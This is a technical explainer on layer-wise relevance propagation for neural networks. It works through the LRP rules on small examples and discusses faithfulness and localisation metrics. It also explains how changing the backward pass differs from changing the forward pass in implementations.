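# Changing the backward pass or the forward pass in relevance propagation: effects on localisation and faithfulness

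## How does relevance propagation work, and how are its explanations judged?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It divides the network's output, such as the score for the class "cat", among the pixels of an image or the words of a text. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. LRP is a family of rules for dividing the score, and two rules can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

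Researchers can change a relevance map by altering the rules that divide the score, which leaves the prediction unchanged, or by altering the network's own computation, which may produce a different model. They usually hope for better localisation, meaning that relevance falls on the object in the image, or better faithfulness, meaning that relevance matches the inputs' effect on the output. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

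### The forward pass, the gradient and the attribution map

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Neuron $k$ takes the activations $a_j$ of the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight $w_{jk}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum $z_k$:

$$z_k=\sum_j a_j w_{jk}+b_k,\qquad a_k=\max(0,z_k)$$

The function $\max(0,z)$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero, so it works like a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The forward pass is the whole computation from the input $x$ to the output $f(x)$.

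A backward pass runs from the output back to the inputs. The familiar one, available in every deep-learning library, computes the gradient. For each input $x_i$, this gives the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. In a ReLU network, the chain rule multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, and a path contributes to the gradient only if all the gates on it are open.

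The gradient answers a narrower question than most users have in mind. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to make the point. Its gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while the user wants to know what makes it a car in the first place. A cheap remedy is gradient × input,

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

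which is large only where the input is present and the output also responds to it. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, derive it from a first-order approximation of the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(0)$. Zero therefore serves as a baseline even when nobody chose it, and they warn that an all-zero input need not be neutral for the model or resemble any real data.

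The scores $R_i$ of all inputs form the attribution map. For an image, the map has the same shape as the input, and people usually draw it as a heatmap, with red for positive relevance and blue for negative.

### The relevance recursion and what conservation buys

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass. The output neuron then receives relevance equal to its own value, $f(x)$. Going down layer by layer, each neuron $k$ splits its relevance $R_k$ into messages $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ to the neurons $j$ that fed it, and each neuron $j$ adds up the messages that reach it:

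$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k}=R_k,\qquad R_j=\sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The left-hand equation is the conservation property at a single neuron. When it holds at every neuron, the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the relevance of the inputs adds up to $f(x)$. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, where whatever enters a junction must also leave it.

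Conservation excludes very few ways of assigning relevance. Bach and colleagues originally defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they gave an example of a conserving scheme that makes little sense. It divides $f(x)$ in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution, so every input gets the same sign as the prediction, even those that contributed against it. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) added two cruder schemes that conserve relevance exactly without using any information about the network's internals. One spreads $f(x)$ evenly over all pixels of every image, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel.

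### The basic rules, worked on one neuron

What separates the rules is how they fix the messages. A single neuron is enough to see the differences. Take

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)\quad\text{at}\quad x=(3,2).$$

The first input contributes $+6$, the second $-2$, and $y=4$. Each rule has to divide this 4.

**LRP-0** divides in proportion to the contributions as they stand:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}R_k$$

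Here $x_1$ receives relevance $\tfrac{6}{4}\cdot 4=6$ and $x_2$ receives $\tfrac{-2}{4}\cdot 4=-2$. The weakness is that the fractions grow without limit as the denominator $z_k$ approaches zero, which happens when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

**LRP-ε** adds a small stabiliser to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_k$:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}R_k$$

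With $\varepsilon=1$ the neuron passes back $(4.8,-1.6)$, which sums to 3.2, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 0.8. The fraction lost is largest at neurons whose contributions almost cancel, so the rule plays down weak neurons and those with conflicting contributions. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, almost no relevance reaches the inputs.

**LRP-γ** gives extra weight to positive contributions. With $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight and no bias, the rule is

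$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)}R_k .$$

For $\gamma=1$, the weight 2 becomes 4 and the weight $-1$ stays the same. The contributions are then 12 and $-2$, which sum to 10, and the relevances are $(4.8,-0.8)$. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, recommend this rule for the lower convolutional layers, where they find it robust.

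**LRP-αβ** treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pots:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\frac{a_jw_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}^+}-\beta\frac{a_jw_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,\ \beta\ge 0$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the supporting inputs share $+8$ and the opposing inputs share $-4$, so the result is $(8,-4)$. (Bach and colleagues write the constraint as $\alpha+\beta=1$, which only flips the sign of $\beta$.) The shares add up to the correct total only if the neuron has inputs of both kinds. If $x_2$ is zero, no input receives the negative share, so the total is twice what it should be. The 2017 tutorial reports that, in practice, a non-zero $\beta$ makes heatmaps sparser. The setting $(\alpha,\beta)=(2,1)$ worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while $(1,0)$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

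**The z⁺ rule** is that setting of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. Only supporting inputs receive anything:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}^+}R_k$$

The neuron gives $(4,0)$. LRP-γ lies between LRP-0, which it equals at $\gamma=0$, and z⁺, which it approaches as $\gamma$ grows.

All of these answers except LRP-ε's sum to 4, so conservation cannot be used to choose between $(6,-2)$, $(4.8,-0.8)$, $(8,-4)$ and $(4,0)$. It does not rule out the senseless schemes either. The even split gives $(2,2)$, and the rule that assigns all the relevance to the first pixel gives $(4,0)$, the same answer as z⁺.

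Biases also affect whether the total relevance is conserved. Bach and colleagues show that under LRP-0 the messages from neuron $k$ add up to $R_k(1-b_k/z_k)$, so the bias keeps the fraction $b_k/z_k$ of $R_k$. If the example neuron has a bias of $+1$, its output rises to 5. The inputs still get 6 and $-2$, and the bias keeps the remaining 1. With a bias of $-1$, the output is 3 but the inputs still total 4, so the bias has added relevance. Redistributing the bias's share to the inputs, or leaving biases out of the denominator as the z⁺ formula above does, conserves the total but credits the inputs with the bias's contribution.

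Relevance propagation is fast to compute. For z⁺, the tutorial breaks the computation into four steps per layer: multiply the activations by the positive weights to get the denominators, divide the incoming relevance by them, multiply the result back through the same weights, and multiply by the activations. Libraries have fast routines for the two multiplications by weights. Samek and colleagues measured 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, against 2.4 for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops.

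People rarely use one rule for the whole network, and instead assign different rules to different layers, a combination called a composite. The formulas are designed for weighted sums followed by a simple activation, so transformers, which multiply activations with one another, need further rules.

### Why LRP-ε approaches gradient × input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same values as gradient × input, although its formula doesn't look like a derivative. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Not Just A Black Box* by following relevance through two layers and showing that the intermediate activations cancel. Samek and colleagues take a slightly different, shorter route.

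Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times some factor, $R_k=a_kc_k$. Insert this into the LRP-ε rule and divide both sides by $a_j$. For an active neuron, with $z_k>0$, the activation $a_k$ equals $z_k$, which gives

$$c_j=\sum_{k:\,z_k>0}w_{jk}\,\frac{z_k}{z_k+\varepsilon}\,c_k .$$

Inactive neurons have zero activation and therefore zero relevance, so they drop out. As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, the fraction goes to 1, leaving a sum of weight times factor over the active neurons, which is the chain rule for the gradient. The relevance at the output is $f(x)$, so the factor there is 1, the derivative of the output with respect to itself. At the input, the factor is therefore $c_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$, and the relevance is $R_i=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

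The derivation requires that the activation functions be piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and that the denominators include the biases. The formula also shows that a finite $\varepsilon$ replaces the 0-or-1 gate with a softer one that opens gradually as $z_k$ grows. In the one-neuron example with $\varepsilon=1$, the gate is $4/5$, so $(4.8,-1.6)$ is gradient × input, $(6,-2)$, scaled by 0.8.

This result means that LRP-0 inherits the problems of gradients, which are noisy in deep ReLU networks. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score itself. They interpret LRP-γ as a smoothed gradient with a bias towards positive values, obtained in one backward pass.

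An example from the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues shows the kind of jump that smoothing removes. They build $\max(x_1,x_2)$ out of ReLU neurons. Gradient × input gives $(3,0)$ at $(3,2)$ and $(0,3)$ at $(2,3)$. All the relevance jumps from one input to the other where they cross, though the function is continuous. On the same network, the z⁺ rule gives $(2,1)$ at $(3,2)$ and changes smoothly to an even split when the inputs are equal. It is less obvious that $(2,1)$ is the better explanation. One could object that $x_2$ deserves no relevance because setting it to zero leaves the maximum at 3, but $x_2$ would determine the maximum if $x_1$ were zero.

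### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left the choice of rule largely to judgement and trial and error. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed later in 2015, is the main attempt to derive the rules mathematically, and it yields the z⁺ rule.

It starts from ordinary Taylor expansion. Choose a root point $\tilde x$, a reference input with $f(\tilde x)=0$, and approximate

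$$f(x)\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

Each term is the relevance of one input. Ideally the root point is the same image without the object, so that the difference $x-\tilde x$ contains the object and little else. For a deep network, the search for such a point is slow and can fail, and the nearest root may look identical to the original image to a person.

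Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. If the relevance of neuron $k$ is $R_k=a_kc_k$, with $c_k$ a positive constant, then $R_k$ is itself a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights, and its roots are easy to write down. To reach a root, the method leaves inputs with negative weights unchanged and shrinks those with positive weights, all in the same proportion, until the neuron's output is zero. Only the inputs that changed receive relevance, each in proportion to $a_jw_{jk}^+$, which is the z⁺ rule. The argument requires non-negative activations, which holds above any ReLU layer, and biases that are zero or negative, so that shrinking the inputs is certain to reach a root.

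In the example, this means holding $x_2$ at 2 and lowering $x_1$ from 3 until $2x_1-2=0$, which gives the root $(1,2)$. The first input moved by 2 and its weight is 2, so its relevance is $2 \times 2 = 4$.

The other rules correspond to other reference points, and it is instructive to compute them:

| Rule | Reference point | Relevance | Value of the neuron there |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | (1, 2) | (4, 0) | 0 |
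| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (6, −2) | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | (4.8, −0.8) | 0 |
| LRP-αβ, (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (8, −4) | 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (4.8, −1.6) | 0.8 |

The αβ point has negative coordinates, which no ReLU layer could produce. The ε point is not a root, because the neuron still outputs 0.8 there, which is the relevance that the stabiliser absorbed. The framework does clarify that choosing a rule amounts to choosing what to compare the input with.

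The z⁺-rule may not make the right comparison. Montavon and colleagues chose the segment on which they look for a root because the search there is easy and stays inside the allowed domain, but the segment need not contain the closest root. In the example, the closest root is $(1.4,2.8)$, an admissible pair of activations, and expanding there gives $(3.2,0.8)$. This is also the result of their $w^2$-rule, which they derive for unconstrained inputs. It assigns positive relevance to $x_2$ even though $x_2$ lowers the output.

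They also require a good heatmap to contain no negative values, which they say assumes a model without contradictory evidence. Bach and colleagues had wanted the sign of relevance to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and considered their toy scheme's inability to do this a flaw. The two papers share most of their authors and appeared within five months of each other.

The theory has another gap below the top layers, where $c_k$ depends on the activations but is treated as constant. This is plausible because the dependence is indirect and diluted by two nested sums, but that argument is not a proof. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) considers root points that vary with the layer's input, as those of z⁺ do. The way the root moves then contributes a term to the relevance function of the layer below, and since the theory barely restricts that movement,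 the term can take any value. The paper concludes that one could justify any explanation this way. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, still cite deep Taylor decomposition as the mathematical justification of LRP. It seems safer to treat deep Taylor decomposition as a good description of what z⁺ computes, and to look to experiments for evidence that z⁺ is the right thing to compute.

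### Measuring faithfulness

Explanations are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct ones. Samek and colleagues point out that a ground-truth explanation would require an expert who already knew how the network decides. The choice of method still affects the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

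Most tests of faithfulness remove parts of the input and watch the output. Pixel flipping is the oldest of them for LRP:

1. Rank the pixels by relevance.
2. Remove the most relevant pixel, for example by setting it to black, and record the new output.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left, then compute the area under the curve of recorded outputs.

A small area means the output dropped quickly, so the map ranked the important pixels first. Researchers often remove small patches instead of single pixels, and for text they set the vector that represents a word to zero.

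On the example neuron, removing $x_1$ first gives the outputs 4, 0, 0 and an area of 2 (joining the points by straight lines). Removing $x_2$ first gives 4, 6, 0 and an area of 8, because $x_2$ was lowering the output. Pixel flipping thus gives the better order the better score. But LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and z⁺ all rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, so they all get the same score, because the test uses only the order of the pixels and not how much relevance each one has.

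Deletion is essentially the same test, usually with the class probability as the recorded output. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and puts back the most relevant pixels first, and a larger area under the curve means a better score.

Two other measures do take the amounts into account. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the output change that the map implies and the change that actually happens:

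$$\mathrm{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i\varphi_i-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation and $\varphi_i$ is the attribution per unit of input, so that $R_i=x_i\varphi_i$. If $I$ removes a set of inputs completely, the first term is the summed relevance of that set. A lower score is better. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation, across random subsets of inputs, between a subset's summed relevance and the drop in output when a baseline value replaces those inputs. The subsets are usually of a fixed size. A higher correlation is better, and the scale of the map does not affect it.

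Inputs can be removed from the example neuron in only three ways. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 4, removing $x_2$ raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. Averaging over these three with equal weight gives the following scores.

| Rule | Relevance | Infidelity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, −2) | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (4.8, −1.6) | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (4.8, −0.8) | 0.69 | 0.99 |
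| LRP-αβ, (2, 1) | (8, −4) | 6.67 | 0.94 |
| z⁺ | (4, 0) | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The one-neuron example shows how much "faithfulness" depends on the measure, although it proves nothing about deep networks. The rule with the lowest infidelity is the only one that breaks conservation. The z⁺ rule reaches a perfect correlation even though it assigns no relevance to an input whose removal changes the output by half, but its infidelity is the same as LRP-0's.

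Evaluation can also become circular when the same test is used to choose a rule and to judge it. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues advises readers whose heatmaps look poor to try more rules and choose the best by pixel flipping. That is reasonable advice, but the chosen rule's good pixel-flipping score is then weak evidence that it is faithful.

A more basic limit of all these tests is that removing pixels can make an image unlike anything in the training data, as a scatter of black pixels does. The network's output may then drop whether or not the missing pixels carried evidence. Samek and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by filling removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm, but a version of it remained. They compared LRP and occlusion with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Integrated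 Gradients had by far the steepest initial drop, which would usually be read as making it the most faithful. But after 10% of its pixels were removed, a picture of a Swiss mountain dog had lost most of its score and still looked almost intact. The procedure had in effect built an adversarial example, an input with tiny changes that mislead the network. The map was faithful in the narrow sense that the removed pixels mattered to the output, but it had not found the pattern that makes the picture a dog.

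Some checks avoid removal altogether. The parameter randomization test, for one, scrambles the network's weights and looks at whether the map changes.

### Measuring localisation

Localisation measures compare the map with an annotation, either a bounding box around the object or a mask of its exact pixels. The pointing game uses only the map's most relevant pixel. A map counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the annotated region, and the score is the fraction of hits over many images.

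The share of relevance inside a mask uses the whole map:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{mask}}R_i^+}{\sum_iR_i^+}$$

The plus signs discard negative relevance, a choice that affects comparisons between rules. For the map $(8,-4)$ and a mask that covers only $x_1$, the share is $8/4$, or 200%, without the plus signs. With them it is 100%, because the opposing evidence at $x_2$ no longer counts. The share also depends on the size of the object. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 60% on an object that fills 60% of the image.

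Neither measure uses the model's output, and both rest on the assumption that the model uses the object, which may be false. When Bach and colleagues applied LRP to an older type of image classifier, built on counts of local image features, the heatmaps for aeroplanes suggested that blue sky helped the classification, while the planes' tails consistently received negative scores. If the classifier did rely on sky, a faithful map would have to put relevance there, and would score worse on both measures than a map that simply outlined the plane.

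The share of relevance inside the bounding box can also be used to judge the model instead of the explanation. The 2017 tutorial describes work in which researchers pooled relevance inside and outside the box to measure how much a model depends on context. They assumed that the explanation was accurate, whereas researchers who use localisation to judge explanations assume that the model relies on the object. Without one of these assumptions, a low share of relevance on the object could mean either that the explanation is poor or that the model uses the background.

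One way to support the assumption is to design the task so that the location of the evidence is known. Montavon and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2015. They placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a one-layer network to output 100 if one of them was between 0 and 3 and 0 otherwise, with a digit from 4 to 9 as a distractor. All four explanation methods they compared assigned most of the relevance to the correct digit. One of them, sensitivity analysis, which scores pixels by the squared gradient, also assigned a considerable amount to the empty border of the image.

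## What is the difference between changing the backward pass and changing the forward pass?

A faithfulness score compares a relevance map with a network, so it matters which network the map describes. This can be unclear with LRP, because people often get new maps by editing the code that runs the network, and an edit that doesn't change the predictions can look almost identical to one that does.

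### Three kinds of change

A backward-only change alters how relevance or gradients propagate backward but leaves every forward value unchanged, including hidden activations. Examples are using LRP-γ instead of LRP-0, and softening the ReLU gates in the backward pass only. The map still distributes the trained network's own output $f(x)$ over the input, so it explains $f$. However, it may distribute that output badly, because the modified derivative is no longer the derivative of $f$, and a rule may produce clean heatmaps by ignoring part of what $f$ computes.

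An output-preserving rewrite changes the network's structure or code but not the function it computes, so the function explained is still $f$. The usual example is canonization, which merges or removes layers such as batch normalization before LRP runs. Gradient × input gives the same map before and after the rewrite, because equal functions have equal derivatives. Other LRP rules may give a different map, because they work layer by layer and the rewrite changes the layers. A mistake in the rewrite can also change the function without anyone noticing.

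A forward change alters the computation and can change the outputs. Someone might swap the activation function of a trained network just before explaining it, or build the change in and train from scratch, as with B-cos networks and networks without biases. Either way, the map explains the new function $g$. If people will use $g$ for their predictions, the map explains the right function, and they only need to check whether $g$ predicts as well as $f$ did. If they keep using $f$, the map can be wrong about $f$ even when it explains $g$ correctly.

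These definitions assume the network's weights are fixed. During training, a modified backward pass changes the weight updates and so produces a different network, even though each forward pass runs as usual.

### A two-unit example

Take a network with two hidden neurons and the input $x=(3,2)$:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

The neuron $h_1$ is the one from the earlier examples and outputs 4. The sum inside $h_2$ is $-1$, so $h_2$ outputs 0 and $y=4$.

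Suppose we apply LRP-γ with $\gamma=1$ only in the backward pass. At the output, $h_1$ receives all 4 units of relevance because $h_2$ contributed nothing. It passes them down as $(4.8,-0.8)$, the same split as when $h_1$ was the whole network.

Now suppose a programmer doubles every positive weight in the network itself and then computes gradient × input. The hidden neurons become $h_1=4\cdot 3-2=10$ and $h_2=2\cdot 3-2\cdot 2=2$, and the output is $y=2\cdot 10-2=18$. The gradient is $2\cdot(4,-1)-(2,-2)=(6,0)$, so the map is $(18,0)$. $x_2$ has zero relevance because $h_2$, which was silent, is now active, and the effect of $x_2$ through $h_2$ exactly cancels its effect through $h_1$. Doubling the positive weights only in the hidden layer doesn't solve the problem, because the output is then 8 and the map is $(6,2)$, with $x_2$ now counting in favour of the output.

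It is instructive to set each input to zero and see how far the output of each network drops.

| Network and method | Output | Relevance | Drop without $x_1$ | Drop without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, γ = 1 in the backward pass | 4 | (4.8, −0.8) | 4 | 1 |
| Boosted weights, gradient × input | 18 | (18, 0) | 18 | 0 |

The map $(18,0)$ matches the drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but it explains the modified network rather than the trained one. Explaining the trained network doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The backward-only map does explain that network, yet it has an infidelity of 1.29 and gets the sign of $x_2$ wrong. The error again comes from $h_2$, which LRP gave no relevance because it was inactive at $(3,2)$. Setting $x_2$ to zero switches $h_2$ on and lowers the output from 4 to 3.

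A good removal score also does not show that a map came from the trained network. Rescaled to a total of 4, the boosted network's map becomes $(4,0)$. Its infidelity on the trained network is 0.33, which is better than the backward-only map's, though in such a small example this is mostly luck.

### How detaching changes the derivative but not the value

Deep-learning libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which records the operations of the forward pass and applies the chain rule to them. Detaching a quantity makes the library treat it as a constant when taking derivatives, but leaves its value in the forward pass unchanged.

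Samek and colleagues use this to make an ordinary gradient call return LRP. Let $z$ be a neuron's original pre-activation, the weighted sum before the activation function, and let $z'$ be the same sum with boosted positive weights. The code replaces $z$ by

$$\hat z=z'\cdot\left[\frac{z}{z'}\right]$$

where the square brackets mark the detached part. For $h_1$, the computation runs as follows:

1. The trained weights give $z=2\cdot 3-2=4$.
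2. The boosted weights give $z'=4\cdot 3-2=10$.
3. The ratio is $4/10=0.4$, and the code detaches it.
4. The product is $\hat z=10\cdot 0.4=4$, so the rest of the network receives the original value.
5. In the backward pass, the library differentiates $z'$ and leaves 0.4 alone. The derivative is $0.4\cdot(4,-1)=(1.6,-0.4)$, where the trained weights would have given $(2,-1)$.
6. Multiplying by the input gives $(4.8,-0.8)$, the LRP-γ result.

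For $h_2$, $z=-1$ and $z'=2$. The ratio $z/z'$ is $-0.5$, so $\hat z=-1$ and the ReLU stays closed. In the boosted network, the ReLU received 2 and opened. The two programs differ only in the multiplication by a detached ratio, but the program that includes it changes only the backward pass, while the boosted network changes the forward pass.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, derive why this works for whole layers. As in the comparison of LRP-ε with the gradient, write each relevance as an activation times a factor, $R_k=a_kc_k$. The γ rule then becomes

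$$c_j=\sum_k\frac{\partial z'_k}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{a_k}{z'_k}\,c_k ,$$

while the ordinary chain rule would have $\partial a_k/\partial a_j$ in place of the first two terms. LRP thus differentiates the boosted sum and multiplies by $a_k/z'_k$, and the detached ratio supplies that multiplication. Schnake and colleagues put the ReLU inside the bracket, whereas Samek and colleagues attach the bracket to the linear layer and leave the ReLU outside. Both versions return the same derivative, since an inactive neuron passes back zero either way.

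The ratio is treated as constant only during differentiation, and the code has to recompute it for every input. Storing the 0.4 and reusing it at $x=(3,0)$ would change the forward pass, because $h_1$ would output $0.4\cdot 12=4.8$ instead of the trained network's 6.

Other rules need only a different $z'$. With the original weights and a stabiliser of 1, $(4+1)\cdot[4/5]$ gives $(4.8,-1.6)$, the LRP-ε result. For the z⁺ rule, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use the sum of the positive contributions alone as $z'$. In the example, $6\cdot[4/6]$ gives $(4,0)$. If a neuron has no positive contributions, the denominator is zero, and they detach the neuron's entire value so that it passes nothing back. LRP-0 needs no edit in a ReLU network, because the plain gradient already computes it. Arras and colleagues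 note that the plain gradient contains no fraction, so it needs no stabiliser and no arbitrary $\varepsilon$ dampens the result.

### Forward hooks

Samek and colleagues install these edits as forward hooks, pieces of code that the library runs whenever it runs a layer and that can replace the layer's output. They use hooks because the standard implementation of LRP loops through the layers in order, which suits VGG-16 but not networks with branches, such as ResNet-50, whose skip connections carry activations past some layers. Automatic differentiation already handles branches. With a hook on every linear and convolutional layer, computing the gradient of the whole network in one call and multiplying it by the input gives the LRP map. The drawback is that each hooked layer has to be evaluated a second time, with the boosted weights.

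Their hook for the first layer shows how much the code can change without changing the output. It implements the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, which uses the lowest and highest values each pixel can have, $l$ and $h$. The edited network takes $x$, $l$ and $h$ as arguments and still outputs $f(x)$, but the map is now the sum of three products, each argument times its own modified gradient. Suppose the inputs of the neuron $h_1$ are pixels between 0 and 4. The rule compares $x=(3,2)$ with $(0,4)$, the input at which the weighted sum is lowest. The differences contribute $2\cdot 3=6$ and $-1\cdot(2-4)=2$, and scaling them to the output of 4 gives $(3,1)$. The second pixel gets positive relevance because its value of 2 lowers the weighted sum less than the maximum of 4 would.

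Schnake and colleagues also use detaching to isolate a single route through a network. They explain graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes and the connections between them, by measuring the relevance of a walk, a sequence of nodes that information passes through from layer to layer. At each layer, they keep the gradient for the node on the walk and detach all the others. Every node still computes its normal value, so the prediction doesn't change. A full explanation takes one forward and one backward pass per walk, which requires a lot of computation on large graphs.

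### Activation functions other than ReLU

Transformers often use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $z$. The usual LRP rule for an activation function $g$ passes relevance through unchanged. Arras and colleagues implement it with the same construction:

$$\hat z=z\cdot\left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]$$

The modified activation function outputs $g(z)$, and its derivative is the detached ratio $g(z)/z$. If $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the output, the relevance of the input is $z\cdot\frac{g(z)}{z}\cdot\delta=g(z)\,\delta$, which equals the relevance of the output. For ReLU, the ratio is 0 or 1, the same as the ordinary derivative, so the gradient doesn't change.

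For SiLU, detaching the ratio can change the sign of the relevance. At $z=-2$ the output is about $-0.24$ and the ratio of output to input is about 0.12, but the ordinary derivative is about $-0.09$, because SiLU slopes downward there. If $\delta=1$, the relevance at the output is $-0.24$. The detached version passes back $-2\cdot 0.12=-0.24$. Gradient × input would give $-2\cdot(-0.09)=+0.18$, which turns evidence against the output into evidence for it.

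At $z=0$ the ratio is undefined. SiLU and GELU, another smooth activation function common in transformers, output zero there, so Arras and colleagues can set the value to a constant zero without losing any relevance. The construction suits functions that pass through the origin. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero.

### Editing the derivative directly

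A programmer can get the same result without changing the forward code. LXT, a toolbox for LRP on transformers, does this for SiLU with a custom function, described in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*. The function's forward pass is the normal SiLU, and its backward pass multiplies by $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)/(x+\varepsilon)$. The documentation credits the approach to Arras and colleagues. They compared their implementation with an older version of LXT that computed relevance explicitly at every layer. Theirs was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the graphics card.

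Researchers who train models with non-differentiable parts face the same choice of implementation. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes two ways to give such a function $h$ the derivative of a smooth stand-in $\tilde h$. One edits the derivative computation directly, and the other replaces each call to $h$ with

$$h^\dagger(x)=h(x)+\big(\tilde h(x)-[\tilde h(x)]\big).$$

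The part in the outer parentheses is always zero, but its derivative is that of $\tilde h$. This additive form would not work for LRP-γ. Applied to $h_1$, it keeps the value 4 but passes back the boosted derivative $(4,-1)$ without scaling it down, so the map is $(12,-2)$, which sums to 10. LRP needs the ratio to bring the total back to 4.

Comparing the outputs and hidden activations of the original and edited networks on a range of inputs is a better way to tell what kind of change an edit makes than looking at where it appears in the code. If both agree up to rounding, the change is very probably backward-only. If the outputs agree but the hidden activations differ, it is a rewrite. If the outputs differ, it is a forward change.

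Keeping the forward values also limits what a backward-only change can do. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), which presents software for smoothing derivatives, recommends keeping the original function in the forward pass because a smooth replacement can have unwanted effects there. But it gives an example where keeping the original function prevents the smoothing from working. In the product $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ with both inputs negative, the derivative with respect to $x$ includes the factor $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, whose forward value is 0. The gradient is therefore zero, however smooth ReLU is in the backward pass.

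### Leaky ReLUs in the backward pass only

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, compared a backward-only change with the corresponding forward change in one experiment. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number, the negative slope, whereas an ordinary ReLU sets them to zero. Their method, ProxyGrad, keeps the ordinary ReLU in the forward pass and uses the leaky ReLU's derivative in the backward pass.

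The goal was to improve activation maximization, which searches for an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The search starts from noise and repeatedly moves the image along the gradient. This can fail even for simple functions. If the function is the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ over all pixels, with pixel values from $-1$ (black) to 1 (white), the best image is all white, but a pixel that starts below zero has no gradient and never changes.

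Leaky ReLUs in both passes solve that problem but can leave another. Linse and colleagues plot the one-pixel function $\mathrm{LReLU}(x)+\mathrm{LReLU}(-0.2x)$ with a negative slope of 0.1. Its value is 0.98 for a white pixel, 0 for a grey one and 0.1 for a black one, so a pixel that starts out dark moves to black and gets stuck there. With a slope of 0.3 in the backward pass only, the search escapes because the computed gradient for dark pixels has the wrong sign: it is $0.3-0.2=+0.1$, while the true derivative is $0.1-0.2=-0.1$.

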